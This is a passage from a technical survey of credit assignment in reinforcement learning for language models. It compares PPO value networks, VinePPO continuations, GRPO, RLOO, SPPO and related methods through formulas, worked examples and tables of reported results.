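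The value network's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which is healthy by the usual measure. It did worse on closer tests, which the paper reports mainly for the 7B model on MATH. The team counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the measured value, and the network's accuracy started low and rose to 65%. The network often gave high values to prefixes that had almost no chance of success and very low values to good ones. The threshold is slightly too strict, because at a true success rate of 0.5 even a perfect prediction would miss the measured value by more than 0.05 about 11% of the time.

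The team then sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the network gave its highest prediction to the best one. Its accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from guessing for most of training and improved only slightly. Some of these sets were probably near ties, since the paper also found that most steps barely change the chance of success. But estimates from a handful of continuations were right much more often, so ties probably don't explain all of the network's errors.

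The network's errors also grew towards the end of a response, where the outcome should be easier to predict. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied.

### Replacing the value network with continuations

VinePPO, the method the paper proposes, uses continuations during training as well as for testing. It removes the value network and estimates the value of each prefix from $K$ continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$, with $K = 9$ by default:

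$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat{A}_t = r_t + \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

To reduce sampling, VinePPO splits each response into steps and gives all tokens in a step the same advantage. It splits GSM8K responses at line breaks and MATH responses mostly at line breaks and punctuation. The policy doesn't train on the continuations.

This estimate leaves the policy gradient unbiased even with one continuation per prefix. On average, $\hat{V}(s_{t+1})$ equals the true value of the prefix that includes the new step. The estimate for the earlier prefix, $\hat{V}(s_t)$, may have a large error, but it acts as a baseline because its continuations are independent of the step the response took. A small $K$ therefore only makes updates noisier. This guarantee holds for the plain policy gradient but doesn't cover the advantage normalization and clipping that VinePPO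 keeps from PPO.

The paper shows several responses with the advantage of each step. In one, the policy finds the vertex of a parabola. The two steps that complete the square have advantages of 0.2 and 0.5, and every other step has 0. In another, the problem requires the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$, but the policy tries to find $f(4)$ instead, and that step has an advantage of −0.6.

A third response adds two fractions. One step has an advantage of −0.3 and the next has +0.4, although neither contains a mistake or a new idea. Noise could produce this pattern, because the first advantage adds the estimate for the prefix that ends between the two steps, and the second subtracts it. One unlucky set of nine continuations therefore lowers the first advantage and raises the second.

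### What VinePPO gained and what it cost

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other baselines with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on the harder MATH problems. At the same accuracy on the training problems, it was also more accurate on new ones. Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9 improved the accuracy of the 1.1B model each time. The extra continuations slowed each training step but saved time overall.

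These are the costs on MATH, with both methods on the same hardware:

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per training step, PPO | 80 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Average time per training step, VinePPO | 380 seconds | 583 seconds |
| Reduction in steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in time to reach PPO's best accuracy | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

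The figures for the larger model are consistent. For the smaller one, taking 9 times fewer steps, each 4.75 times as long, should cut training time by a factor of only about 1.9. Either VinePPO's early steps were much faster than its average step, or one of the figures is wrong. VinePPO also saves memory because it doesn't need a value network, which for a 7B policy takes about 112 GB, including the optimizer's data.

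PPO and VinePPO differ both in how they estimate values and in how they use them. Kazemnejad and colleagues count only the first difference when they argue that the comparison isolates credit assignment. PPO ran at λ = 1, where the advantages include noise from later tokens even with a perfect value network. VinePPO avoids most of that noise by comparing the values of neighbouring prefixes, as PPO would at λ = 0. PPO couldn't safely do the same because its value network was too unreliable. VinePPO's gain therefore comes from both having accurate values and being able to rely on them. Running VinePPO with its estimates used only as a baseline would separate these two effects.

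### Other tests of the same ability

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, froze a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy and trained a value model on its responses. They tested the value model on about 5,000 prefixes from 1,000 mathematics problems, using 20 continuations per prefix as the reference. On problems it had not trained on, its average error was 0.161 at λ = 1. A baseline that ignored the prefix and predicted the average reward of 40 responses to the prompt had an error of 0.164. Training the value model on the test data reduced its error only to 0.152, and its predictions still clustered tightly around the prompt average. Part of each error comes from sampling noise in the reference. When the true success rate is 0.5, an estimate from 20 continuations is off by about 0.09 on average.

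The team's Numca method takes responses that the policy has already written, groups those that have produced the same numbers so far, and uses each group's average final reward as the value. This lowered the error to 0.136 without extra sampling. GRPO with Numca then beat plain GRPO on five of six mathematics tests. On science questions, where numbers are rarer, Numca was no better than the prompt average. A second method, Hista, groups responses by the similarity of the model's internal states.

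Wang and colleagues checked only whether the value model predicted the right direction of change between neighbouring fixed points in each response. PPO's value model was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, which is no better than chance. In one response, the policy's success rate fell by 0.992 after it wrote the false claim "The only solution is x=0", but the value model's prediction rose by 0.036.

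Their remedy, TPPO, changes what the value model outputs. Bayes' rule gives the effect of one token on the log-odds of success:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

Suppose the policy succeeds from a prefix half the time, and the next token is twice as common in successful continuations as in failed ones. The odds of success then go from 1:1 to 2:1, so the value rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A standard value model predicts the value of each prefix separately. TPPO's model outputs one number per token, adds up all the numbers so far and converts the sum to a probability. It learns from the same final rewards as a standard value model.

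TPPO raised average mathematics scores over PPO by 7.0 points on a 4B Qwen model and 8.4 on an 8B one. But with the policy frozen, its value model predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard model with the same loss. For changes larger than the sampling noise, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. An improvement of two or three points seems too small to explain the gains in mathematics, so the new design probably also helps in some other way.

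*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tests a value model that writes out an assessment before giving its estimate, and repeats the ranking test with different numbers of candidates. As the number grew, an ordinary value model's accuracy fell quickly towards chance, while the accuracy of the model that wrote an assessment stayed well above chance. That model also had a lower average error on one mathematics dataset, 0.053 compared with 0.067, though writing an assessment takes more computation than producing a single number.

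### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this failure value flattening, meaning that predictions stay comparatively flat while the measured values change sharply within a response. They trained a 4B Qwen model with PPO on mathematics problems. At each of 19 evenly spaced points in 64 responses, they measured the value by sampling 128 to 256 continuations, stopping once the estimate was precise enough. The measured changes between neighbouring points ranged widely, but the predicted changes stayed close to zero. During training, the value model got better at telling successful responses from failed ones, while its predictions within each response became flatter.

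The team found the same pattern in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the predictions became smoother and less accurate. Undertraining could be part of the cause, since a larger grid has more squares to learn about.

They propose two causes. The first is that every prefix in a response has the same training target, the final reward $R$. With the mean and variance taken over all tokens in the response, and $\bar V$ as the average prediction, the squared loss splits into two parts:

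$$\text{mean of } \big(R - V(s_t)\big)^2 = \big(R - \bar V\big)^2 + \text{variance of } V(s_t)$$

The second part penalises any variation within the response. If a successful response has predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the loss is 0.25 + 0.087, or about 0.337. Predicting 0.5 throughout would lower the loss to 0.25, even if the varied predictions were exactly right.

This penalty can explain only part of the flattening. Over enough responses, the squared loss is still smallest when every prediction equals the true value, because failed responses from the same prefixes pull the predictions the other way. Flattening must therefore also depend on how a network learns from limited data. The second cause is the similarity between neighbouring prefixes. They share nearly all their tokens, and the team found that they produce similar internal states and gradients. Thousands of positions in a successful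 response then update the network in almost the same direction, so it learns that the response succeeded but not where it improved.

The remedy, SP³O, applies the value loss at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth at 95% for long responses. The value model still makes a prediction at every token, and the policy update doesn't change. Compared with PPO, the squared error in the shape of the predictions was 36% lower at the first point, 11% lower at the second and 21% lower at the third. The policies improved too:

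| Average score | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B model | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Mathematics, 8B model | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| General reasoning, 4B model | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| General reasoning, 8B model | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

The gains were clear for the 4B model and modest for the 8B model. Using four or eight points worked about as well as using three, but with 16 or 64 the training reward fell towards that of ordinary PPO.

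One ablation doesn't fit the proposed causes well. When the team placed the three points at random, the 4B model scored 36.6, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random placement limits the variance penalty to three positions, as fixed placement does. It also keeps the points well separated, since the closest two of three random points are on average an eighth of the response apart, or 500 tokens in a 4,000-token response. Li and colleagues read the result as support for spacing, but coverage of the end of the response may matter more. Without the extra point at 95%, accuracy fell only from 45.6 to 44.1, but the share of repetitive output rose from 1.1% to 18.3%.

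All these runs used λ = 1, so the flat predictions did harm by leaving more noise in each batch, not by biasing the expected policy gradient.

### Giving the value model hidden information

Judging a half-finished solution is hard for a value model without access to the answer. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) makes this easier by giving the value model information that the policy doesn't receive. In the paper's Sudoku task, the policy fills in one cell per turn. An ordinary value model has to work out whether each new digit is consistent with the full solution, which amounts to solving much of the puzzle. The privileged value model receives the completed grid, so it only has to compare the new digit with the correct one.

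Training on hidden answers doesn't distort the policy at λ = 1, as long as the extra information is independent of the next token given the prefix. This is because the value model's prediction is only a baseline at λ = 1.

A reference answer meets this condition because it's fixed before the policy writes anything. Other responses to the same prompt and their rewards also meet it, because the policy samples each response independently. The response's own later tokens, its reward and any feedback on it don't meet it. If the value model received the final reward, for example, it could predict that reward perfectly. Every advantage would then be 0, and the policy would learn nothing.

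Extra information can never make an ideal predictor's baseline worse, but a real network may do worse if the added text is long or confusing. A real network may also benefit from information that its input already implies. For example, the solution to a Sudoku follows from the puzzle, so adding it wouldn't improve an ideal predictor's baseline, but it may help a network that can't solve the puzzle.

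The team trained a 4B Qwen model on three kinds of task:

| Task | Extra information for the value model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, a set of generated puzzles | The correct answer | Better than the ordinary value model, with one or eight responses per prompt |
| CodeIO, predicting a program's input or output | The three other responses and their rewards | Better than the group average, while the ordinary value model was slightly worse than it |
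| Sudoku over many turns | The completed grid | The largest improvement |

The privileged value model gave the highest reward in every setting. The CodeIO result applies most widely, because the value model needs no reference answer there. The ordinary and privileged value models used the same computing resources, but the runs with a group average used two fewer eight-GPU machines, so only the comparison between the two value models is matched for compute. The rewards come from two or three seeds per task and were measured during training, not on a separate test set.

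The privileged model also explained more of the variance in rewards on every task. This measure pools different prompts, so it has the same weakness as the explained variance that made PPO's value network seem to work well. The improvement confirms that the advantages were less noisy overall, but only a test with continuations could show whether the model had learned to identify decisive steps.

The same paper offers a safer way to use an ordinary value model. TETHER blends its prediction with the average reward of the other responses to the prompt:

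$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,\bar{R}_{\text{others}} + \rho\, V(s_t)$$

Training starts at $\rho = 0$. After each batch, the method finds the $\rho$ that would have best predicted that batch's rewards, smooths it, and uses it for the next batch. Fitting $\rho$ on the current batch would let the baseline depend on the rewards it's supposed to predict. TETHER beat the ordinary value model on all four test tasks, including formal mathematics. It also beat the group average on two tasks, matched it on CodeIO, and still did worse on Sudoku.

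### Long responses, larger models and preference rewards

The number of tokens needed for continuations grows quickly with response length. For a 1,000-token response split into steps of 100 tokens, sampling nine continuations from the start of each step takes about 50,000 tokens, or 50 times the length of the response. For a 10,000-token response with steps of the same size, it takes about 4.5 million, or 450 times the length. Longer steps reduce the number of tokens needed but spread each advantage over more of the response.

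Continuations take more work when the agent acts on other software, because feeding back the text doesn't restore that software's state. In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), which studies agents that repair computer networks, each continuation requires rebuilding the simulated network, reintroducing its faults and replaying every earlier action. Valuing every action in 30 recorded runs would take 114,520 resumed episodes and an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours. Continuations are therefore much more practical for checking a value model on a sample of prefixes than for computing every advantage in training.

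The direct tests of value accuracy used policies of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward. A larger value model might track steps better, since it could follow more of the reasoning. But the responses it scores would probably also be longer, which would make the steps harder to track.

These experiments also don't show whether a value model's predictions flatten when the reward comes from human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates value training with a response that a reward model scores at 0.73, and uses 0.73 as the target at every token. Li and colleagues blame the same kind of repeated target for flattening. But dialogue responses are often shorter than mathematical reasoning, and their quality may change gradually instead of depending on one step, so flat predictions might be more accurate for them.

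The same measurement also works with preference rewards. *MAVIS* (2025) uses Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data to train value models that guide a policy's choices during generation. Each training target is the average reward-model score of several continuations. To test a PPO value model in a similar way, researchers could sample many continuations from prefixes of a dialogue response, score each one with the reward model, and check whether the value model's predictions rise and fall with the average scores.

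## What is gained and lost by dropping the value model?

If a value model predicts little more than the average reward for each prompt, a developer can sample several responses and average their scores instead of training a second network. Chen and colleagues ran PPO on several sources of training data, and the value model's predictions drifted towards this average every time.

Dropping the value model also saves memory. *Back to Basics* notes that PPO keeps up to four models loaded: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. PPO trains only the policy and the value model, so removing the value model roughly halves the training state if the two are the same size.

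### The case for one action per response

*Back to Basics* argues that modeling partial responses is unnecessary because the reward model gives a true reward only to complete responses. The paper therefore treats the whole response as one action.

This premise isn't enough for the conclusion, because a partial response has a value even when it has no reward, since some beginnings lead to success more often than others. The conclusion also depends on the noise from a single final reward being small enough that reducing it isn't worth the added bias. According to the paper, the noise should be small because a pretrained model, unlike one that starts from random weights, puts nearly all its probability on one token at most steps.

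The main evidence is a PPO experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue data. The reward rose each time λ was increased, from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Removing PPO's clipping, which affected less than 5% of the loss on average, made no meaningful difference. Across Llama and Pythia models, on dialogue and on Reddit summaries, the plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate.

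In the λ experiment, value predictions were a poor substitute for the final reward, but this doesn't show that a value model is useless, because the run at λ = 1 still used one as its baseline. The clipping result is also indirect evidence, since the learning rate affects how far the policy moves on each batch as much as noise does. The responses in these experiments were also short, at about 100 tokens in Wu and colleagues' dialogue experiments. On responses of up to 8,192 tokens, Li and colleagues found that gradient variance rose sharply before training collapsed.

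### Baselines from other responses

The plain policy gradient with the whole response as one action has been known as REINFORCE since the 1990s. *Back to Basics* combines it with a baseline from a 2019 paper, and the result is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO. For each prompt, the policy writes $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the others:

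$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Leaving a response's own reward out of the baseline makes the baseline independent of that response, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains.

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in the same year, in *DeepSeekMath*. It subtracts the mean $\bar{R}$ of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

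$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

DeepSeek later used GRPO to train R1, a model that writes out long reasoning. Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers have largely abandoned value models since then.

If the policy writes eight responses to a problem and two are correct, the group's mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433.

| | Each of the 2 correct responses | Each of the 6 wrong responses |
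|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out advantage | 1 − 1/7 ≈ +0.86 | 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29 |
| Reward minus group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO advantage | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Including a response's own reward in the mean only multiplies every leave-one-out advantage by $(G-1)/G$, here 7/8, so the expected update is slightly smaller but points in the same direction. GRPO normally also keeps PPO's clipping and puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, though many developers of reasoning models have dropped that penalty.

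### Every token gets the same number

Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage. If one of the six wrong responses has nine correct steps followed by an arithmetic error, GRPO gives the correct steps the same advantage as the error, −0.58.

Comparing responses can still show which steps tend to lead to correct answers. Suppose both correct responses and two of the wrong ones begin by factoring an equation, while the other four begin by guessing a solution. The advantages for the factoring step add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.31, and those for guessing add up to about −2.31. GRPO therefore makes factoring more likely without using a value model to evaluate that step. This works best near the start, where responses still have steps in common. After a few hundred tokens, almost every prefix is unique, and the policy can only learn from patterns that recur across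 many prompts.

An accurate value model could still separate good steps from bad ones at that point, and VinePPO's gains over GRPO indicate how much this could help.

### What the two divisions change

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives more weight to prompts with a low success rate. In very large groups, the division changes the objective for a prompt with success rate $p$ from $p$ to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A developer might want extra weight on hard problems, but a problem that the policy solves 99% of the time gets as much extra weight as one it solves 1% of the time.

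When responses are scored only as right or wrong, small groups limit how much dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge advantages. Wei and colleagues calculate that in groups of up to 16 responses with mixed results, the standard deviation is at least 0.24. It can't exceed 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies advantages by between 2 and about 4.

Continuous scores have no such floor. If a reward model's scores for eight summaries differ by only 0.01, GRPO scales these differences up until they count as much as those between an excellent summary and a terrible one. Wei and colleagues measured the problem in Pendulum, a simulated task in which a motor swings up a pole. In episodes of 25 actions, the 95th percentile of group standard deviations was 22 times the 5th percentile early in training and 657 times later. GRPO did worse than Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard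 deviation. In episodes of five actions, the ratio reached 300,000 but did no harm, because even the smallest batches were enough to learn that task.

The original GRPO loss also averages over the tokens within each response before averaging over responses. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a factor of $1/T_i$, where $T_i$ is the length of response $i$. If we hold the baseline fixed at $b$ and leave out the other division, the policy maximises the average of $(R-b)/T$ instead of the average reward. With $b = 0.25$, a wrong response of 500 tokens counts as −0.0005 and one of 5,000 tokens as −0.00005. Training therefore favours long failures over short ones, and short successes over long ones. More samples can't remove this distortion, because it changes the objective. VAPO avoids it by giving every token in the batch equal weight.

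### Groups in which every response scores alike

If all the responses in a prompt's group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal. At a success rate of 1%, eight responses all fail about 92% of the time (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92), and at 99% they all succeed just as often. The share of groups without signal can therefore grow as the policy improves. With four responses per prompt, it is 12.5% at a success rate of 50% and about 66% at 90%.

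Groups whose responses all get the same reward contribute no gradient, but they don't bias leave-one-out estimates. At a 1% success rate, most groups contain only failures, but the rare success gets an advantage of +1, and the average over many groups is still the true gradient. Replacing the group mean with a value model that only predicts the prompt's difficulty would hardly help, because each failed response would then get an advantage of just −0.01. To help more, the value model would have to identify failed responses that came close to succeeding. For example, if a failed response had a 30% chance of success just before a mistake ruined it, the mistake would get an advantage of −0.3 at λ = 1.

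Developers often discard uniform groups or sample more responses for them. *Neos* (2026) trains an agent to combine web search with visual reasoning. It gives uniform groups priority for extra samples, up to one and a half times the normal group size, and postpones the question if the results are still uniform. Expanding a group from eight responses to the maximum of twelve raises the chance of at least one success only from 8% to 11% when the success rate is 1%. The method also keeps at least one success when it trims the group back to its normal size, so one success in twelve becomes one in eight, which overstates the policy's success rate.

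Problems that the policy essentially never solves are harder to handle. *POPE* (2026) reports that training on them stalls even with large batches or longer runs, while the policy keeps improving on easy problems. To find such problems, the team sampled up to 128 responses per problem, each up to 32,000 tokens long, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A problem with a 1% success rate would still go unsolved in all 128 attempts 28% of the time, so this test can't fully separate problems the model rarely solves from those it never solves.

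Better credit assignment doesn't help when there is no success to assign credit for. *What Can You Do When You* (2025) tests this with a model that has to find a path between two points in a graph, a task it never solved at the start. Dr. GRPO and VinePPO both ended with zero success on the test set, as did a method that rewards progress and one that trains for the best of several attempts. VinePPO failed because when every continuation from every prefix fails, all the estimated values are zero, and so are their differences. Training on an equal mixture of these graphs and easier ones worked with only the final reward.

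Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, instead make the hard problem easier with hints that the model generates. Both remedies change which problems the policy attempts. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) proposes a third approach, NAPO, which changes the update. It measures how uncertain the policy was at each token and compares the responses in a group by this measure. On a mathematics dataset where Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially succeeded less than 20% of the time, NAPO reached first successes earlier with the same number of rollouts. That dataset was a much easier starting point than the graph task because the model could already solve some of the problems.

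### The cost of sampling in groups

GRPO samples several responses per prompt to compute its baseline. It trains on all of them, so the main drawback is that each update covers fewer prompts. With 512 responses per update, groups of eight cover 64 prompts, while a method that needs only one response per prompt can cover 512.

GRPO also can't compute any advantages for a group until its slowest response has finished. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this wait for agents, whose tasks vary widely in length. It samples one response per prompt and uses the batch's average reward as the baseline, with no value model. With the same loss and data, it scored within 0.5 points of a strengthened group method.

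A batch average is a worse baseline for a prompt whose success rate is far from that average. The average squared advantage, which largely determines the noise, is $p(1-p)$ with an exact prompt baseline, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt. A leave-one-out baseline multiplies this by $G/(G-1)$ for a group of $G$ responses, and a fixed baseline $b$ adds $(p-b)^2$. For a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, the average squared advantage is 0.09 with the exact baseline, 0.10 with leave-one-out in a group of eight, and 0.25 with a batch average of 0.5. At a success rate of 50%, the batch average gives 0.25 and leave-one-out gives 0.29. Sampling one response per prompt is therefore most attractive when prompts are similar in difficulty.

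A learned baseline can adjust to difficulty without needing a group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, train a value model that sees only the prompt and predicts the probability of success. The policy writes one response, and every token gets the advantage

$$\hat{A} = R(x,y) - V(x)$$

The team tested this sequence-level PPO on two reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

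| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 1 | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| GRPO | 8 | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 1 | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| SPPO with a 1.5B value model | 1 | – | 58.6 |

SPPO's and GRPO's scores differ by about one point or less, and the paper gives no error bars. The larger practical gain is speed. SPPO matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster, in about 22 hours on the 7B model. The smaller value model also cut memory use by 12.8% without lowering the score, which suggests that predicting whether a model will solve a problem is much easier than solving it.

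The paper's explanation for PPO's weaker results is less convincing. In its plots, the value model separates correct from wrong responses only near the end, so late tokens in correct responses have advantages close to zero. The paper treats this as a failure of credit assignment, but an exact value model would also give tokens near-zero advantages once the answer was settled, and at λ = 1 this would only remove noise. The weaker results must come from other errors in the value model or from some other problem in training.

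SPPO doesn't solve credit assignment either, although the paper claims it does. One of its diagrams labels the variance as independent of response length. That's true of the advantage, which is a single number, but the gradient still sums one noisy term per token.

*V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines the average reward of a few responses with the prediction of a pretrained value model, so it uses both kinds of baseline. The value model takes a description of the policy's abilities as input, so it doesn't need retraining whenever the policy changes.

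### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use a single batch size. That choice may determine which method does better, because larger batches average out noise but not bias. In their experiments on λ, Wei and colleagues also compare the two methods across a wide range of batch sizes.

GRPO and PPO used the same policy loss and differed only in their advantages and in how they sampled prompts. GRPO divided by the standard deviation in the language-model runs and usually sampled 16 responses per prompt, while PPO sampled one. PPO used VAPO's length-dependent λ, in which a larger $\alpha$ means less reliance on the value model.

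In the mathematics runs, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. In the agent runs, Qwen3.5-4B worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests scored the result. These are the average test scores:

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
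| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agent | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agent | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agent | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO led by up to 2.7 points in mathematics and 5.9 points in the terminal, and both leads disappeared at the largest batches.

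At the smallest batches, part of PPO's lead in mathematics may come from GRPO's small groups. With four responses per update, GRPO had two groups of two. If the policy solves a problem half the time, both responses get the same reward in half of such groups, which then provide no signal. Small groups can't explain the terminal results, because GRPO used groups of 16 at every batch size there. But with 128 responses per update, those groups covered only eight tasks, while PPO covered 128.

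Using groups of 16 doesn't seem to have hurt GRPO in large batches. The team measured the cosine between the true gradient and updates computed from 4,096 responses. In every setting it checked, the cosine for groups of 16 was within 0.015 of the cosine for the best group size.

#### Longer tasks need larger batches

The formula for the expected cosine also predicts where the two methods cross. If PPO has alignment $c_P$ and noise $\nu_P$, and GRPO has $c_G$ and $\nu_G$, GRPO points closer to the true gradient when the batch is larger than

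$$B^* = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2 - c_P^2}$$

Suppose PPO has $c_P = 0.8$ and $\nu_P = 100$, and GRPO has $c_G = 1$ and $\nu_G = 1{,}000$. The two methods cross at 1,500 responses, or at 15,000 if the task is ten times as noisy for both.

The clearest test comes from simulated control tasks in which only the episode length changed and the whole reward came at the end. In Pendulum, GRPO needed 4 episodes per update to overtake PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ when each episode had 5 actions, 256 when it had 25, and 65,536 when it had 200. In HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, PPO with a larger $\alpha$ still led at 200 actions with the largest batch.

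GRPO's measured noise also grew with length. When the number of actions rose from 5 to 200, a factor of 40, the noise grew by a factor of about 41 in Pendulum (from 13 to 533) and about 28 in HalfCheetah (from 144 to 4,032). This is close to the proportional growth in the example with one decisive token.

The language-model results agree with this pattern but are weaker evidence for it. GRPO caught up with PPO at a batch size of 2,048 responses on terminal tasks, compared with 1,024 or 256 in mathematics, depending on $\alpha$. However, the two settings also differed in the model, the type of task and the training method, and the team tested no batch sizes between 512 and 2,048 on terminal tasks.

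#### Which method is cheaper?

With small batches, the value model saved more compute than it used. PPO with 128 responses per update scored 33.8 in the terminal for an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed 512 responses per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9. These figures leave out about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the value model, but even if all of that were counted toward a single run, PPO would use less than half as much compute as GRPO. At 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

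Generating responses took about 80% of GRPO's computing time in the terminal setting. This estimate leaves out other work that agents require, such as running the software they act on. The more resources each response takes, the stronger the case for a value model that reduces the number of responses needed.

#### Limits of the comparison

The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so their error bars reflect variation across repeated tests but not across training runs. The mathematics results average three training runs.

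The team also used the same policy learning rate and the same number of updates at every batch size. In mathematics, a run with the smallest batches used 3,200 responses in total, and one with the largest used about 3.3 million. Small, noisy batches often work better with a lower learning rate and more updates, so tuning GRPO might have narrowed PPO's lead.

PPO's value model received a hidden reference answer and solution in mathematics, and the hidden grading tests and target state in the terminal. When the team repeated the mathematics experiment without the hidden information, the average test score changed by at most 0.3 points. This is surprising because the information had greatly improved the value model's predictions, which at the last token explained 97% of the variance in rewards with it and 53% without it. The predictions improved mostly towards the end of the response, where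 fewer tokens remain for a better baseline to affect. The team did not report the same test for the terminal, where PPO had its largest lead, so developers who can't give a value model the grading tests might see a smaller benefit.

### Why does training work without a value model?

Asadulaev and colleagues try to explain why GRPO trains strong reasoning models without a value model, when reinforcement learning theory predicts that such methods should be bad at assigning credit over long sequences. They propose that the policy's own gradient computation does part of the credit assignment that a value model would otherwise do.

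To compute the gradient, training software runs backwards through the network. A transformer's attention lets each token use the internal states of earlier tokens, so the backward pass carries a signal from later tokens to those earlier states. Asadulaev and colleagues compare this with an idealised system in which every step is a smooth function of the one before. There, the signal that reaches a state $s_t$ is on average the slope of the value function:

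$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_t} \,\middle|\, s_t\right] = \frac{\partial V(s_t)}{\partial s_t}$$

This slope gives the direction in which a small change to the state would raise the expected reward.

Text generation isn't differentiable, because the policy picks a discrete token at each position. The backward pass can bypass that choice via attention, but it can't go through the choice itself, so part of the gradient is missing. The paper bounds the missing part at each position by a constant times $\sqrt{H_t/\log|V|}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy's choice, a measure of its uncertainty, and $|V|$ is the number of possible tokens. Since a pretrained policy is nearly certain about most tokens, the paper argues that little of the gradient is missing.

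Under this bound, the missing part can be largest when the model faces a real choice between tokens, and the decisive steps, where credit matters most, are likely to involve such a choice. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the square root is 0.07 for a choice between two options at 99% and 1%, and 0.25 for a fifty-fifty choice.

In GRPO, the backward signal starts from the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, each multiplied by the same advantage. It therefore indicates how to make the rest of the response more or less likely, but contains no information about which token earned the reward. The same signal flows back through attention when a model learns to imitate text. In the example with one decisive token among a thousand, the noise from the other 999 would remain.

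GRPO's success has a simpler explanation. The final reward gives the right gradient on average, most tokens in a pretrained model's responses add little noise, and large batches average out much of the rest. The paper also predicts that reinforcement learning helps most at pretraining checkpoints that can already transmit useful credit but still have room to improve. The simpler explanation leads to much the same prediction, because a policy needs some successes to learn from and some failures left to correct.

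## Can a final reward be divided among the tokens?

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and a trained value model often does little better. Another option is to deliver parts of the reward earlier. If a reward model scores a finished response at 1, the training software can split that 1 into smaller rewards along the response, so that PPO doesn't have to propagate a single late reward back to every token. Several methods do this without new judgements of the individual steps, deriving the split from the reward model itself or from the comparisons used to train it.

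### Shares of the finished response's score

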